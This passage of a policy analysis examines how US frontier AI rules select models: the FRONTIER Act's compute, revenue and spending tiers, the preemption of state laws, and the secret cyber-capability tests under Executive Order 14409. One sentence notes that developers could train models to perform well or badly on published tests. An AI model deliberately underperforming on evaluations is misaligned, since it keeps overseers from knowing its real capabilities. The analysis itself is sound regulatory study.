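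*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which an expert group prepared at Governor Newsom's request, was sceptical of general thresholds based on developer size. It described training compute as the most attractive measure of development cost, but said that for most purposes it worked best combined with other measures. It described thresholds based on risk evaluations and real-world impact as promising but hard to put into practice. It advised policymakers to choose thresholds that suit a policy's aims and to update them as the technology changes.

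SB 53 uses revenue as well as compute, but only to decide which covered developers have additional obligations. To cover capable models that need little compute, a law would have to make the second measure sufficient for coverage on its own.

### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

A federal bill now before Congress uses research spending, but only after a compute test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. It then sorts the developers of these models into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

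| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | safety framework and annual audit |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The spending figure includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so it is much broader than the compute cost of one model. But a developer must meet both the revenue and spending conditions to move up a tier.

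Three developers that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations show how this differs from the states' revenue test:

- A manufacturer earns $2 billion a year and has spent $300 million on AI in three years. It is large under the state laws but not under the federal bill.
- A startup earns $100 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI in three years. It is large under the federal bill but not under the state laws.
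- A research company has spent $3 billion but earned nothing. It is not large under either.

Neither the bill nor the state laws would cover any of the three if all their models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The FRONTIER Act therefore adopts the entity-based proposal's spending measure but not the feature that would help most with sparse models.

The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If better sparse designs made a model trained with 2×10^25 operations dangerous, these instructions would favor lowering the compute threshold, but Congress would have to pass another law to do so.

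The bill's emergency power has the same gap. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not use that section against a sparse model trained with 10^25 operations, even if it posed the same risk.

### How the bill counts later training

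The bill uses the states' phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power", so idle experts add nothing to the count. It does not define an operation either, and none of the regulations it requires would specify how to count one.

The bill treats later training differently from the state laws. The state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The bill ends the same list instead with "other substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that requires a new risk assessment. Its examples include adding a feature or releasing the model's weights.

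That definition is poorly suited to counting training operations. A developer can release weights without doing any training, and can do a great deal of reinforcement learning without changing how it deploys the model. The word "other" could also mean that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count only when they are substantial modifications. Trahan's summary supports that reading, since it mentions only the original run and "any subsequent substantial modification".

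The earlier 300-billion-parameter example crosses the states' threshold only because of its reinforcement learning, so under that narrower reading it might stay below the federal one. The better reading is that the later training counts, because the bill expressly names reinforcement learning. The Under Secretary could settle the question in the criteria for substantial modifications, which the bill would require within 180 days.

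### Would federal law replace the state definitions?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision targets. The state definitions could remain in law, but far fewer duties would be attached to them.

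The bill's predecessor was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the same two representatives. It would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework. If a federal override of state laws took effect immediately, a state requirement for a model above 10^26 operations could end months before the federal one began.

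Trahan has since changed her approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the outline she released on 19 November 2026 would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear whether the compute and spending thresholds will change too.

Under the new approach, a state's counting method could affect whether its law survives. If New York counted repeated forward passes and the federal government did not, New York's law would cover some sparse models that the federal law missed, which would be a good reason to call it more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who would decide whether a state law is more protective among the unsettled questions.

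None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on H.R. 9925 since it was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance the new version without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the prospects of a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place. But Keith reports that two of three speakers at a December panel did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and the third questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

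### The cyber tests in Executive Order 14409

The federal government already has a way of selecting models that does not use compute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that reaches a threshold on those tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

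The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

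A test of cyber capability measures only how well a model performs, so it applies to sparse and dense models in the same way. Suppose a sparse model trained with 10^25 operations and a dense model trained with 2×10^26 can both break into the same test systems, with the same tools and number of attempts. They get the same result, although a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover only the dense one. Officials don't need to know how many experts either model has, or whether its developer repeated any forward passes.

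Sparsity could still matter if the testers limited computing instead of attempts. A model with 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones takes about 98 billion operations to process a token in normal use. A dense model of the same total size takes 3.2 trillion. With the same amount of computing, the sparse model could process about 33 times as many tokens and make many more attempts. An attacker using the sparse model would have the same advantage. The testing method is classified, so outsiders do not know which limit applies.

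The order's test is also narrow. It would not designate a sparse model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon but ordinary at hacking. A compute threshold is less precise, but it does not require policymakers to know in advance which danger to test for.

### Less notice and less certainty

A developer can forecast a model's training operations from its planned design, but nobody can measure its hacking ability before the model exists.

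The government therefore gets less warning too. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report plans for large training runs, while the new order relies on developers to bring models to the government. Testing a partly trained model would give some notice, but its abilities might improve sharply before training ends.

Planning is harder still if the capability threshold is secret. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warns that the government may never publish it, so developers may have to ask whether their models are covered. Before the tests existed, the firm predicted that the federal definition would cover few models beyond those that existing compute thresholds already cover, given the administration's preference for light regulation. But the order does not limit the designation to models trained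 with a large number of operations.

Agencies have good reason to keep some tests secret, since a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train models to do well or badly on it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests keeping the detailed AI tests secret but publishing a simpler measure, based on computing or capability, so developers know when to expect a review. She points out that export rules have long used published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while agencies kept their assessment methods classified.

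If officials reviewed only models above a published threshold of 10^26 operations, an efficient sparse model below it would never undergo the cyber tests. A published capability measure would avoid this problem, and so would a compute measure that officials could set aside when they had other evidence of danger.

### The framework by December 2026

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No public version appears to have followed by December.

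OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review. Neither companies nor the government have to publish results or disclose who participated, according to CBS News. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any sparse model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations has been designated under the tests. Such a designation would be the clearest evidence of how the tests differ from the state laws.

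The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Foreign developers of open sparse models could easily be among those who decline, since they have less reason to cooperate with US agencies. The government could still test a model after its developer published the weights, but it would lose the chance to prepare before release.

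Participation may be less voluntary for US companies than the order suggests. De Mooy argues that AI companies probably go along with government pressure because resisting it would harm them more. She cites a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order.

The administration's later measures have not introduced a public threshold. On 29 September, six leading companies signed a one-page accord with the White House and promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes these commitments as voluntary. On 4 October, Trump announced a group of senior officials to coordinate federal AI policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days.
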